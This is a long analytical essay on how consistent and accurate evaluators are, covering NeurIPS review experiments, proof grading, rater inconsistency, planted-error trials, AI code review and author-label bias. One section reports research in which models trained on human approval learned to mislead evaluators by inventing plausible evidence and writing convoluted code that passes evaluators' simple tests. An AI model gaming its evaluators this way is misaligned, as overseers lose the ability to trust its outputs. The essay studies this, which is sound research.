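Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the 2014 experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers at random into two committees. Each committee reached its own decision on these papers, and the submitting authors replied to the two sets of reviews separately. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

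| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74 percent, and disagreed on the other 43. Since each rejected about three-quarters of the papers, they would have agreed on 61 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or 0.33.

Rejections were much more repeatable than acceptances. Committee 2 rejected 82 percent of the papers that Committee 1 rejected, but accepted only 51 percent of those that Committee 1 accepted, so a different committee would have replaced about half of the conference programme. The committees split on 26 percent of papers. Cortes had guessed 25 percent, Lawrence 20 percent, and the median public forecast was around 30 percent. Although people had expected roughly this much disagreement, many were still surprised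 by what it meant for the accepted papers.

By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and the new chairs wanted to know whether decisions had become less consistent. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compared two committees' decisions on 882 papers, without telling the committees about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 percent, compared with the 35 percent expected from random decisions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 percent. Kappa is 0.34 if the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews are counted as rejected by both committees, and 0.31 if they are excluded. Consistency had not clearly changed since 2014, although the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a modest change.

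Many of the splits were close calls. The area chairs, who oversaw the reviewers, had marked which of their recommendations could have gone the other way. If splits over those papers count as agreement, the committees disagreed on only 16 percent of papers. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions although each was unanimous, so even a unanimous decision can depend on who is on the committee.

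The committees agreed even less on which papers were exceptional. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethical review, again with only three in common.

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. They calculate that if the conference had accepted every paper that an area chair had marked as a borderline rejection, the acceptance rate would have risen from 23 to 34 percent, and the share of accepted papers that the other committee would have rejected would have fallen from 51 to 43 percent. But two committees that accept more papers overlap more by chance. In both cases, the share was 35 percent lower than random decisions would have given, so accepting more papers wouldn't have made the committees any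 better at agreeing, although fewer authors would have missed out because of bad luck.

*Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) proposed a simple model of the 2014 results. A committee rejects every paper that falls below a basic standard, then flips a biased coin for each of the rest. François took 60 percent as the share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject, which is higher than the published table supports. Fitting his model to the table instead gives a standard that 52 percent of papers meet and a 51 percent chance of acceptance for each of those. The model then predicts 22 joint acceptances and 43 splits, as in the experiment. A model with two adjustable numbers can match almost any such table, so the fit doesn't prove that referees behave this way. Committees that score papers on a continuous scale, with a lot of noise, could produce the same result.

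Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the inconsistency in about 6,000 individual review scores. Differences between papers accounted for 1.28 of the variance, differences in reviewers' severity for 0.24, and the residual for 1.27. Severity was therefore a minor problem, and after correcting for it, half the variance in a single score came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective because reviewers judge qualities such as novelty differently, but it also includes any errors caused by misreading or haste.

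Individual opinion doesn't seem to explain all the disagreement. If half the variance in one reviewer's score is shared, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the average scores of two groups of three reviewers. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with a predicted 0.50, but that prediction applies to single reviewers. Reviewers therefore seem to have agreed more with members of their own committee than with the other committee. They may have influenced each other in discussion, which would make a panel look more reliable to its own members than it is. In 2021, the correlation between committees was 0.575 for the initial scores and 0.586 for the final ones, so discussion and the authors' replies hardly increased agreement between the committees.

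Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the papers submitted in 2014. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no relation to later citations (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with higher scores received more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying the best ones.

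That conclusion fits the high agreement on rejections, but the citation evidence has limits. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the measures covers a narrow range. And citations measure influence, which depends on fashion and the authors' fame as well as quality. The results still suggest that a referee's score shouldn't be used to rank accepted papers.

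### Experts grading AI-written proofs

We might expect mathematicians to agree more than conference referees, since a proof is either correct or not. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on research-level problems that AI systems had tried to solve. The mathematician who wrote a problem normally grades each attempt without knowing which system produced it. The main grade is 0 for no progress, 1 for minor, 2 for major and 3 for full progress. The grader also answers eight yes-or-no questions about particular errors and achievements. To check the grading, the organisers had several people independently grade answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of gradings.

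The two graders gave the same main grade in 56.2 percent of pairs, and grades within one point of each other in 89.6 percent. Schmitt and colleagues call the agreement high based on the second figure. However, two people choosing among the four grades at random would be within one point of each other 62.5 percent of the time.

A difference of one point can also affect the benchmark's main result, the share of problems that a system solves completely, because that share depends on whether graders give a 2 or a 3. The best two systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 49 and 46 percent of the problems, so a few one-point disagreements could reverse their order.

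Agreement on the yes-or-no questions varied widely. The last column of the table gives the highest kappa possible at each level of agreement if both graders answer "yes" equally often.

| Question | Same answer | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% | 0.63 |
| Useful progress | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| Invented facts | 74.4% | 0.49 |
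| Conceptual error | 74.0% | 0.48 |
| Calculation error | 70.4% | 0.41 |
| Mathematical insight | 68.9% | 0.38 |
| Faulty logic | 66.7% | 0.33 |

The true kappas are probably lower, because the column assumes that graders answer "yes" half the time.

The graders nearly always agreed on whether the end result was correct, but they agreed much less on what was wrong with the argument. Kappa for faulty logic was at best about as high as for the NeurIPS committees' decisions. A developer can therefore rely on one mathematician's grading to count correct results, but it is less reliable for finding out why a system fails.

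Some of the disagreement came from plain mistakes. Schmitt and colleagues inspected the cases and found that the second grader had sometimes marked a solution wrong because she didn't know that a result the AI cited existed and applied. This may be one reason graders agreed about invented facts only 74 percent of the time, even though they could check whether a theorem exists.

The people who write the problems know their own specialities better and probably make this mistake less often, so agreement among them could be higher than in the test. But in ordinary use only one person grades each attempt, so there is no second grader whose disagreement might expose a mistake.

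### Screening studies and rating their flaws

Systematic reviewers write down their eligibility criteria in advance, partly so that different people apply them the same way. *Effectiveness of booster strategies to promote physical activity maintenance* (Tarantino, Ntoumanis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed trials that used follow-up contacts, such as phone calls, to keep people active after an exercise programme. The screeners had 18,253 titles and abstracts to screen and used ASReview, a machine-learning tool that helps people find the relevant ones early. They could stop once they had seen 730 irrelevant records in a row.

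The team then read the remaining articles in full. Two of four researchers independently decided whether each article met the criteria. For the 40 trials that met them, two researchers also rated the risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in a trial's methods could have distorted its results.

Tarantino and colleagues report an average kappa between pairs of researchers of 0.47 for full-text screening and 0.35 for risk of bias. The agreement expected by chance averaged 66 and 57 percent. These figures imply that the researchers agreed on roughly 82 percent of screening decisions and 72 percent of risk-of-bias ratings. The kappas are low partly because most decisions fell into the same category. Even so, the researchers disagreed on more than a quarter of their ratings of how trustworthy a trial was, which readers of a review use to decide how much to believe its conclusions.

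Tarantino and colleagues settled disagreements about eligibility through discussion and consulted senior colleagues, so the final list of trials didn't depend on one person's first impression. This works only if two people judge the same article and somebody compares their answers. The researchers didn't calculate agreement for the titles and abstracts because they had screened them in ASReview, so we don't know how consistent the human judgments were at the one stage where AI ranked the evidence. Errors at this stage can be hard to notice, because a study that a screener wrongly discards never reaches the two people who read the full texts.

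A single review can't show how much reviewers usually agree, and its kappas also depend on its share of eligible articles.

### Asking the same person again

A test-retest study can show whether people who disagree each have a settled view.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether evaluators agree with themselves. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored information about the participant. Participants could call one answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

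The evaluators preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent). When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (59 percent) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few people and comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. Switching from preferring one answer to calling them equal also counted as inconsistent, so not every inconsistency was a reversal.

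The study nevertheless rules out some common explanations for disagreement. Participants were the users themselves, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. Each participant was compared only with herself, so differences in values between raters can't explain the results either. Some participants' needs may have changed, for instance because they had solved their original problem. Apart from such changes, most of the inconsistency was probably occasion noise.

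This noise limits how well any system can predict a person's choices. If each participant has a stable preference, and each choice matches it with the same probability, then a 74 percent repeat rate for strong choices puts that probability at about 85 percent, leaving ties aside (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.74). Even a system that always predicted the stable preference would then predict only about 85 percent of strong choices correctly. The same calculation gives a limit of 71 percent for weak choices. The researchers' own system predicted 73 percent of strong choices, about 12 points below the limit. They left weak preferences out of this test because people were so inconsistent about them.

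Ghafouri and colleagues used software to search two larger collections that developers and researchers already use for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. A pair counted as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the usual difference. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

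Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the answer 10, 50 and 100. Another exchange, in which the chatbot correctly explained the rules on burying a geocache, got 89 and 15 from the same person.

These examples don't show how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 71 had different answers, which the person may have had a good reason to score differently. Only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 of those came from the same AI system. Even those 44 can't be used to calculate a rate, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having inconsistent scores.

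Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had misunderstood the task or not read the answer in four. In the remaining case, they thought the person had a real but unsettled view. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classed as "no opinion", but this was almost inevitable because the criteria included whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content.

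Inattention could also have produced these scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but people can pass those checks and still rate a dull item carelessly. Either way, a developer who trains a chatbot on one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting learns nothing useful about that person's preferences.

PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for requests they considered equivalent despite different wording. Across three such pairs, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The group's average also fell from 80 to 65 between these two versions, so the wording seems to have caused bias as well as noise.

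However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, the researcher counted two harmless but different questions as equivalent: which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold, and where the bank's chief executive went to college.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If inconsistent raters really are more lenient, they push the overall average towards "harmless".

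But this analysis measures inconsistency across different requests on the same theme, such as privacy, rather than by repeating a judgment. It compares the variance of a person's scores on that theme with the variance of random sets of the same person's scores. Suppose five privacy requests range from trivial to serious. A rater who gives all of them 90 will tend to look consistent, while one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will tend to look inconsistent, although she may be the more careful judge. Her average is also lower, so she looks more lenient. Part of the correlation could therefore come from people who distinguish between mild and serious requests.

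The same problem affects the finding that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and counting a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 requests compared with drawing from everyone, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

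Some verdicts may therefore have flipped only because different people were voting. Comparing random halves of the raters would show how many flips to expect from this alone. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would lead to a better chatbot.

The measure, whatever exactly it captures, varies more with the theme than with the rater. Age, education, politics and other traits explained very little of the variance. After the analysis allowed for them, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between raters for only about a tenth. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers couldn't solve the problem by screening out a recognisable type of bad rater.

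### Disagreement as a difference in values

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault. They argue that people hold different values and that a majority vote discards the minority's views. Researchers in pluralistic alignment have proposed systems that represent the whole range of opinion or adapt to each user. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that values differ, but argue that developers first need to check whether a rater has a preference to represent.

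The objection applies well to disagreement about harm, and to Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, who disagreed about how a chatbot should treat someone in distress. It also applies to some of the disagreement at NeurIPS, where one referee may value novelty and another rigour. Cortes and Lawrence even argue that inconsistency can be useful. If committees make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, because a shared mistake could shut out one type of paper everywhere.

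This argument is reasonable when authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. It is weaker when a single panel's verdict is final, as when a developer uses one set of ratings to train a chatbot for millions of people. Even at NeurIPS, a submission normally gets one set of reviewers, and their assignment decides whose values count. The reviewers' preferences may all be legitimate, but the author's result still depends partly on chance.

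A difference in values doesn't explain why a mathematician rejected a proof because she hadn't heard of a theorem, or why one person scored the same greeting both 10 and 100.

The three-day retest is harder to classify. Someone who sees advantages in both answers may prefer one most of the time and the other occasionally. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference, for example when a rater chooses the same answer in 75 percent of contexts. They don't accept it when the rater has no preference at all, or when the choice depends on things a chatbot shouldn't learn from, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers. The retest had only 75 repeats from ten people, which is too few to show which explanation fits the participants who changed their minds.

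Consistent answers don't prove a difference in values either. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own scores exactly on a retest, so retesting wouldn't reveal that they were answering different questions. A researcher would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

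## How often evaluators miss errors or reject sound work

Evaluators who agree may still be wrong. Researchers can measure how often by planting errors in a document and counting how many the evaluators find, or by resubmitting work that experts have already accepted and counting how often evaluators reject it.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

The best-known planted-error tests come from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight.

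Schroter and colleagues then ran a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individual reviewers varied a good deal. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites figures for trial manuscripts with nine planted errors, in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none.

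The trial's main purpose was to test training. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), the first report of the trial, found that reviewers in the two trained groups caught on average about 3.0 and 3.1 of the nine major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.1 in the control group. On the third paper, about six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

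Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often (84 and 92 percent, against 76 percent of the control group). Rejection was the right verdict, because every paper in the trial was badly flawed. But without sound papers for comparison, we can't tell how much training improved the reviewers' ability to distinguish sound papers from flawed ones and how much it just made them stricter. A reviewer who criticises more things will catch more of the planted errors even if her judgement is no better.

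The rejection figures also show that counting missed errors exaggerates how often bad papers get through. The control group found less than a quarter of the major errors, yet three-quarters of its members recommended rejection, since one serious flaw is reason enough. Suppose a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. She would miss every error in a nine-error paper only 4 percent of the time, but she would miss the error in a single-error paper 70 percent of the time. The single-error paper is probably closer to what a journal needs its reviewers to catch.

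Journals use several reviewers partly because a single reviewer misses many errors. If three reviewers worked independently and each had a 30 percent chance of catching any given error, together they would catch 66 percent of errors. But some errors are much easier to see than others, and the *BMJ* reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often. Suppose each reviewer has a 55 percent chance of catching each error in the easier half and a 5 percent chance for each in the harder half. Each would still catch 30 percent on average, but three together would catch only 53 percent. About four-fifths of the gain from adding the other two reviewers would come from the easy errors, and all three together would catch only 14 percent of the hard ones.

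### Whether anyone could have found the errors

The errors planted in the papers from Schroter's trial were probably detectable from the text alone. For an October 2026 preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, Brian and colleagues gave those papers to 15 AI models. According to a Polish news account, GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 percent of the planted errors and even the weakest found more than half. The preprint reports that the human reviewers found 27 percent. That is slightly below the rate implied by Schroter's counts of major errors, perhaps because it includes minor errors too.

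The models might have remembered the old papers from their training data, so the researchers added 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. These papers contained the same 14 types of error, and the top score was 99 percent.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Nobody had told the *BMJ* reviewers to list every error, so some may have stopped once they found a good reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in GeekWeek, objects that an AI model doesn't stop looking. The models can also draw on reporting standards that were not yet in general use in 2008.

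Stopping early at a fatal flaw can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40 percent of them mentioned the biased randomisation. These reviewers had no fatal flaw to stop at, and they missed most of the errors even though they had good reason to list what needed fixing if they thought the paper was publishable after revision.

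The scoring may also have favoured the winning model. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news account, reports that two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key. Anthropic makes both of these models and the winning one. A fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than asking which review is better, but a generous judge could still count a vague remark as a detected error. The human figure comes from the older study, so different judges probably scored the people and the models.

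The bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of a false-alarm rate for humans, because the *BMJ* reviewers never received a paper without planted errors. When the models read such papers, they still reported flaws in 14 to 29 percent of cases, though some of those flaws may have been real. The models also criticised unaltered articles from leading medical journals, most often because the results didn't sufficiently support the conclusions. If people raise far fewer false alarms than the models, part of the difference between 27 and 96 percent reflects how readily each group reports flaws.

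### Sound work that maintainers turned down

Measuring false rejection requires work that is known to be good. The main test for AI-assisted evidence is METR's study of AI-written code changes, because the maintainers in it also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They approved 32 of these again (68 percent) and asked for more work on the other 15.

METR used this result to adjust the AI systems' scores. If maintainers would approve only 68 percent of work that deserves approval, an AI system whose changes were all as good as the merged ones would score 68 percent. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises a raw score of 34 percent to 50 percent.

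This is the standard correction for evaluators' error rates, with false acceptance set to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, the formula becomes

θ = (observed + 1 − 1) / (0.68 + 1 − 1) = observed / 0.68.

Assuming that maintainers never accept flawed changes favours the AI systems. Suppose maintainers accept 34 percent of a batch of changes, and would accept 68 percent of sound changes and 10 percent of flawed ones. The estimated share of sound changes in the batch is then (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41 percent, rather than the 50 percent estimated with no false acceptance.

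METR has a little evidence on this assumption. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 software issues, and found an acceptable change for only one issue. METR counts that case as a mistake by the tests, though it could equally be a mistake by the maintainer. These changes had faults that a test could detect, so the result is only weak evidence about how often maintainers miss subtler faults.

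The 68 percent is based on only 47 changes, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent. Over that range, the corrected score of 50 could be anywhere from 43 to 63. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

Its main conclusion still holds. On average, the AI systems' scores on the automated tests were 35 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24 points higher than the corrected ones. Those two gaps imply that about 58 percent of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23 percent. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39 percent of the AI changes that had passed, compared with 68 percent of the human ones. Their strictness could explain the whole gap between tests and people only if they approved just 39 percent of sound work, which is well below the bottom of the interval.

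The remaining 32 percent are probably not all false rejections. The maintainers were reviewing changes for old issues, each uploaded to a copy of the project as it stood at the time. Projects tighten their standards, so a maintainer may reasonably reject a change that a colleague merged years ago. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests, but that isn't the same as seeing the results. Some of the original approvals may also have been wrong.

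Some of the changes that the maintainers turned down were also close to acceptable. The maintainers rated about 40 changes at least four-fifths of the way there. If those include all 32 that they approved, about eight of the 15 others needed only finishing touches. In ordinary work, the programmer would make these and resubmit. METR points out that the AI systems had no chance to do this, so it doesn't treat their low acceptance rate as a limit on what they can do.

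However, maintainers may have recognised changes that their own project had merged. If so, 68 percent is too high, and they would reject unfamiliar work of the same quality more often.

Nobody independently checked whether the maintainers' objections to the AI changes were correct. Some objections were about style or project conventions, which are largely up to the maintainers. Others were that the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and maintainers can be wrong about that.

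### Errors in work that is trained to win approval

Chatbots are often trained on thousands of their reviewers' past verdicts, unlike the people who wrote the merged changes and the *BMJ* test papers. If evaluators tend to miss a certain type of error, training on their approval can make that type more common, although no one intends it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in two models that were small even then. One model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so few people could have finished one in that time. The other model wrote short programs. Ten students with programming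 experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues took the correct verdicts from people who worked without time limits and from full sets of software tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice. To compare false acceptance fairly, the researchers used only questions the model got wrong both before and after the training.

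| Task and what the training rewarded | False acceptance, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts on this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. On the programming task, they worked no less hard after the training, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

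The programs show how this happened. Before the training, a faulty program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some faulty programs passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. The code was also harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on the tests that the model had learned to pass. In one example, the evaluator rejected a program from before the training that passed 58 percent of the full test set, but approved a later one that passed only 27 percent. On the reading task, the model made up more plausible evidence after the training and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

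Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for correctness, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved this time, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused the larger rise, rather than further training as such. On the reading task, part of the difference arose because the new reward did not train the model to argue well. Its arguments were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as withholding approval.

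Another weakness of the setup is that the programming model never trained on human verdicts. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the official set. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63), but it is not surprising that a model trained to pass simple tests also passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

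A more serious doubt about the reading task is whether the model could see the passage. The paper's list of training data gives the model's input as the question and the answer options, and doesn't mention the passage. Without it, the model had little chance of becoming more accurate, and inventing evidence was almost the only way to improve its score. However, Wen and colleagues describe cases in which the model quoted fragments of the passage. A developer's chatbot would normally have access to the document, so the result may apply less well to it if the model in the study didn't.

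METR's study includes later models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and its evaluators were maintainers who knew the code far better than Wen's students did. Reviewing much as they normally would, the maintainers rejected most of the AI changes that had passed the tests, sometimes because they thought the change didn't work. But METR did not compare models before and after approval-based training, so its study can't show whether that training still makes errors harder to catch.

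### From tests to ordinary work

The computational biologist Heng Li (2026) grants in *Is AI review better than human review?* that AI is good at spotting errors, but argues that tests with errors planted in clinical trials have little in common with ordinary paper review in the life sciences. Referees there also have to decide whether the central idea holds up and whether the experiments address it, and a list of 14 errors doesn't measure those judgments. Clinical trials also follow unusually strict methods, which makes departures from them easier to list and look for. Ruslan Rust, who led the preprint, would leave novelty and wider context to human reviewers. But he disagrees with Li about whether people should still check the methods unaided, which Rust calls increasingly dangerous and unethical.

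Planted errors may give a misleading measure even of how well reviewers spot errors. Altering one sentence of a finished paper can make it contradict another, which makes the error easier to find than a natural one. Natural errors often follow from a misunderstanding that runs through the whole paper, so the paper appears consistent. On the other hand, a reviewer facing 14 errors at once may not bother with the smaller ones.

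Natural errors do get past reviewers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a Stanford-led study in which an AI tool counted objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas and calculations, in papers presented at NeurIPS. The average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Such tools sometimes flag correct results, and many of the errors may be trivial. More importantly, the counts can't give a miss rate, because they cover only errors that remained in the published papers, and nobody knows how many others reviewers caught and researchers fixed.

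The share of flawed items in a test also affects how evaluators judge them. Wen and colleagues deliberately balanced most of their sample between right and wrong outputs. An evaluator who learns that half the items are flawed has good reason to be suspicious. If only one in twenty is flawed, as might be true of a good chatbot on routine questions, the same person will probably relax, miss a larger share of the errors and reject sound work less often. Tests on a balanced batch would then understate the share of errors that evaluators miss in daily use.

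Evaluators may also behave differently because they are being tested. Wen and colleagues paid their reading evaluators twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and dismissed those who did badly in practice rounds. METR offered maintainers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Both studies' incentives should encourage more care than usual. But METR's maintainers were making hypothetical decisions and would not have to deal with the consequences of the code they approved.

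In 1998, Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers find more weaknesses when they know they are being studied. Most of their reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, but one group received the flawed paper as an ordinary submission. The groups did not differ significantly in how many weaknesses they found. The average was only two out of eight, so reviewers who tried harder because they were being studied could have found many more.

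## Experiments that change only the stated author

Evaluators often know, or think they know, who made the work they are judging. To measure how much this affects their verdicts, researchers show the same work to different people and change only the stated author. Some experiments compare well-known human authors with unknown ones. Others tell some readers that a text came from a person and other readers that the same text came from an AI system.

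### Famous and unknown authors

In 2017 the organisers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, split its reviewers into two groups, only one of which saw the authors' names and institutions. Each paper had four reviewers, drawn from both groups. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two groups' recommendations on the same papers.

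Seeing the names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for authors at top universities and 2.10 for authors at top companies. If a reviewer had a 25 percent chance of recommending a paper without seeing the names, seeing them would raise that chance to about 35 percent for a famous author and 41 percent for an author at a top company. For female authors the multiplier was 0.78, which would lower the chance to about 21 percent, but this result was not statistically significant.

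Authors' names also influenced which papers reviewers bid for before reviewing began. Reviewers who could see the names bid for 22 percent fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions. If people tend to choose papers from laboratories they admire, those papers may get friendlier reviewers.

Huber and colleagues (2022), at the University of Innsbruck, asked 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his former PhD student Sabiou Inoua. Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Pandora's Box*, an article that describes the experiment. Each researcher was given only Smith's name, only Inoua's or neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5 percent agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7 percent of those who saw no name and 28.5 percent of those who saw Inoua's.

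People who agree to review because they see Smith's name may already admire him, so comparing their scores with everyone else's would be unfair. Huber and colleagues therefore took the reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them a version of the paper with Inoua's name, Smith's name or no name. Rejection rates were 65 percent under Inoua's name, 48 percent under no name and 23 percent under Smith's. This is a very large effect, and no reviewer saw a false name, since both men had written the paper. But the experiment used only one paper and two authors with an extreme difference in fame, and the reviewers knew they were in an experiment.

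Smaller differences in status seem to matter less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports only weak evidence that reviewers of abstracts favour authors from high-status countries and institutions.

### AI labels on stories

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans (2026) ran the largest set of experiments on the AI disclosure penalty, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants. Participants typically read a poem or short piece of prose that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some that AI had written it and others that a person had. Participants then rated it on measures such as creativity and enjoyment.

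The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an announcement from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. At that rate, a score of 5.0 would fall to about 4.7. The label significantly lowered at least one rating in 15 of the 16 experiments. In the other, it did so only when the researchers also gave the AI a name, a picture and other humanlike features. In two repeat experiments, the label lowered ratings with or without those features.

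Raj, Berg and Seamans tried many ways of reducing the penalty, but none worked reliably. They varied the narrator's perspective and the characters, and had some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. They also told some participants to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry. Ratings fell about as much when participants were told that a person had written the piece with an AI tool as when AI was the only stated author.

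One experiment used prize-winning stories from a human writing competition and still found a penalty for the AI label, so poor AI writing can't explain the result. The researchers think the main reason is that readers see AI writing as less authentic. When their analysis held perceived authenticity constant, the penalty was no longer significant. However, the same people rated both the story and its authenticity, and someone who dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason. The last experiment took place in June 2024, and readers may have become more used to AI writing since then.

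*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a newer and much smaller test, found that the stated author had no statistically significant effect on creativity, enjoyment, originality or willingness to recommend the story. Each of the 254 participants saw one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words, with either a human author's name, the name of the AI system Claude, or no author. This result appears at first to contradict the findings above.

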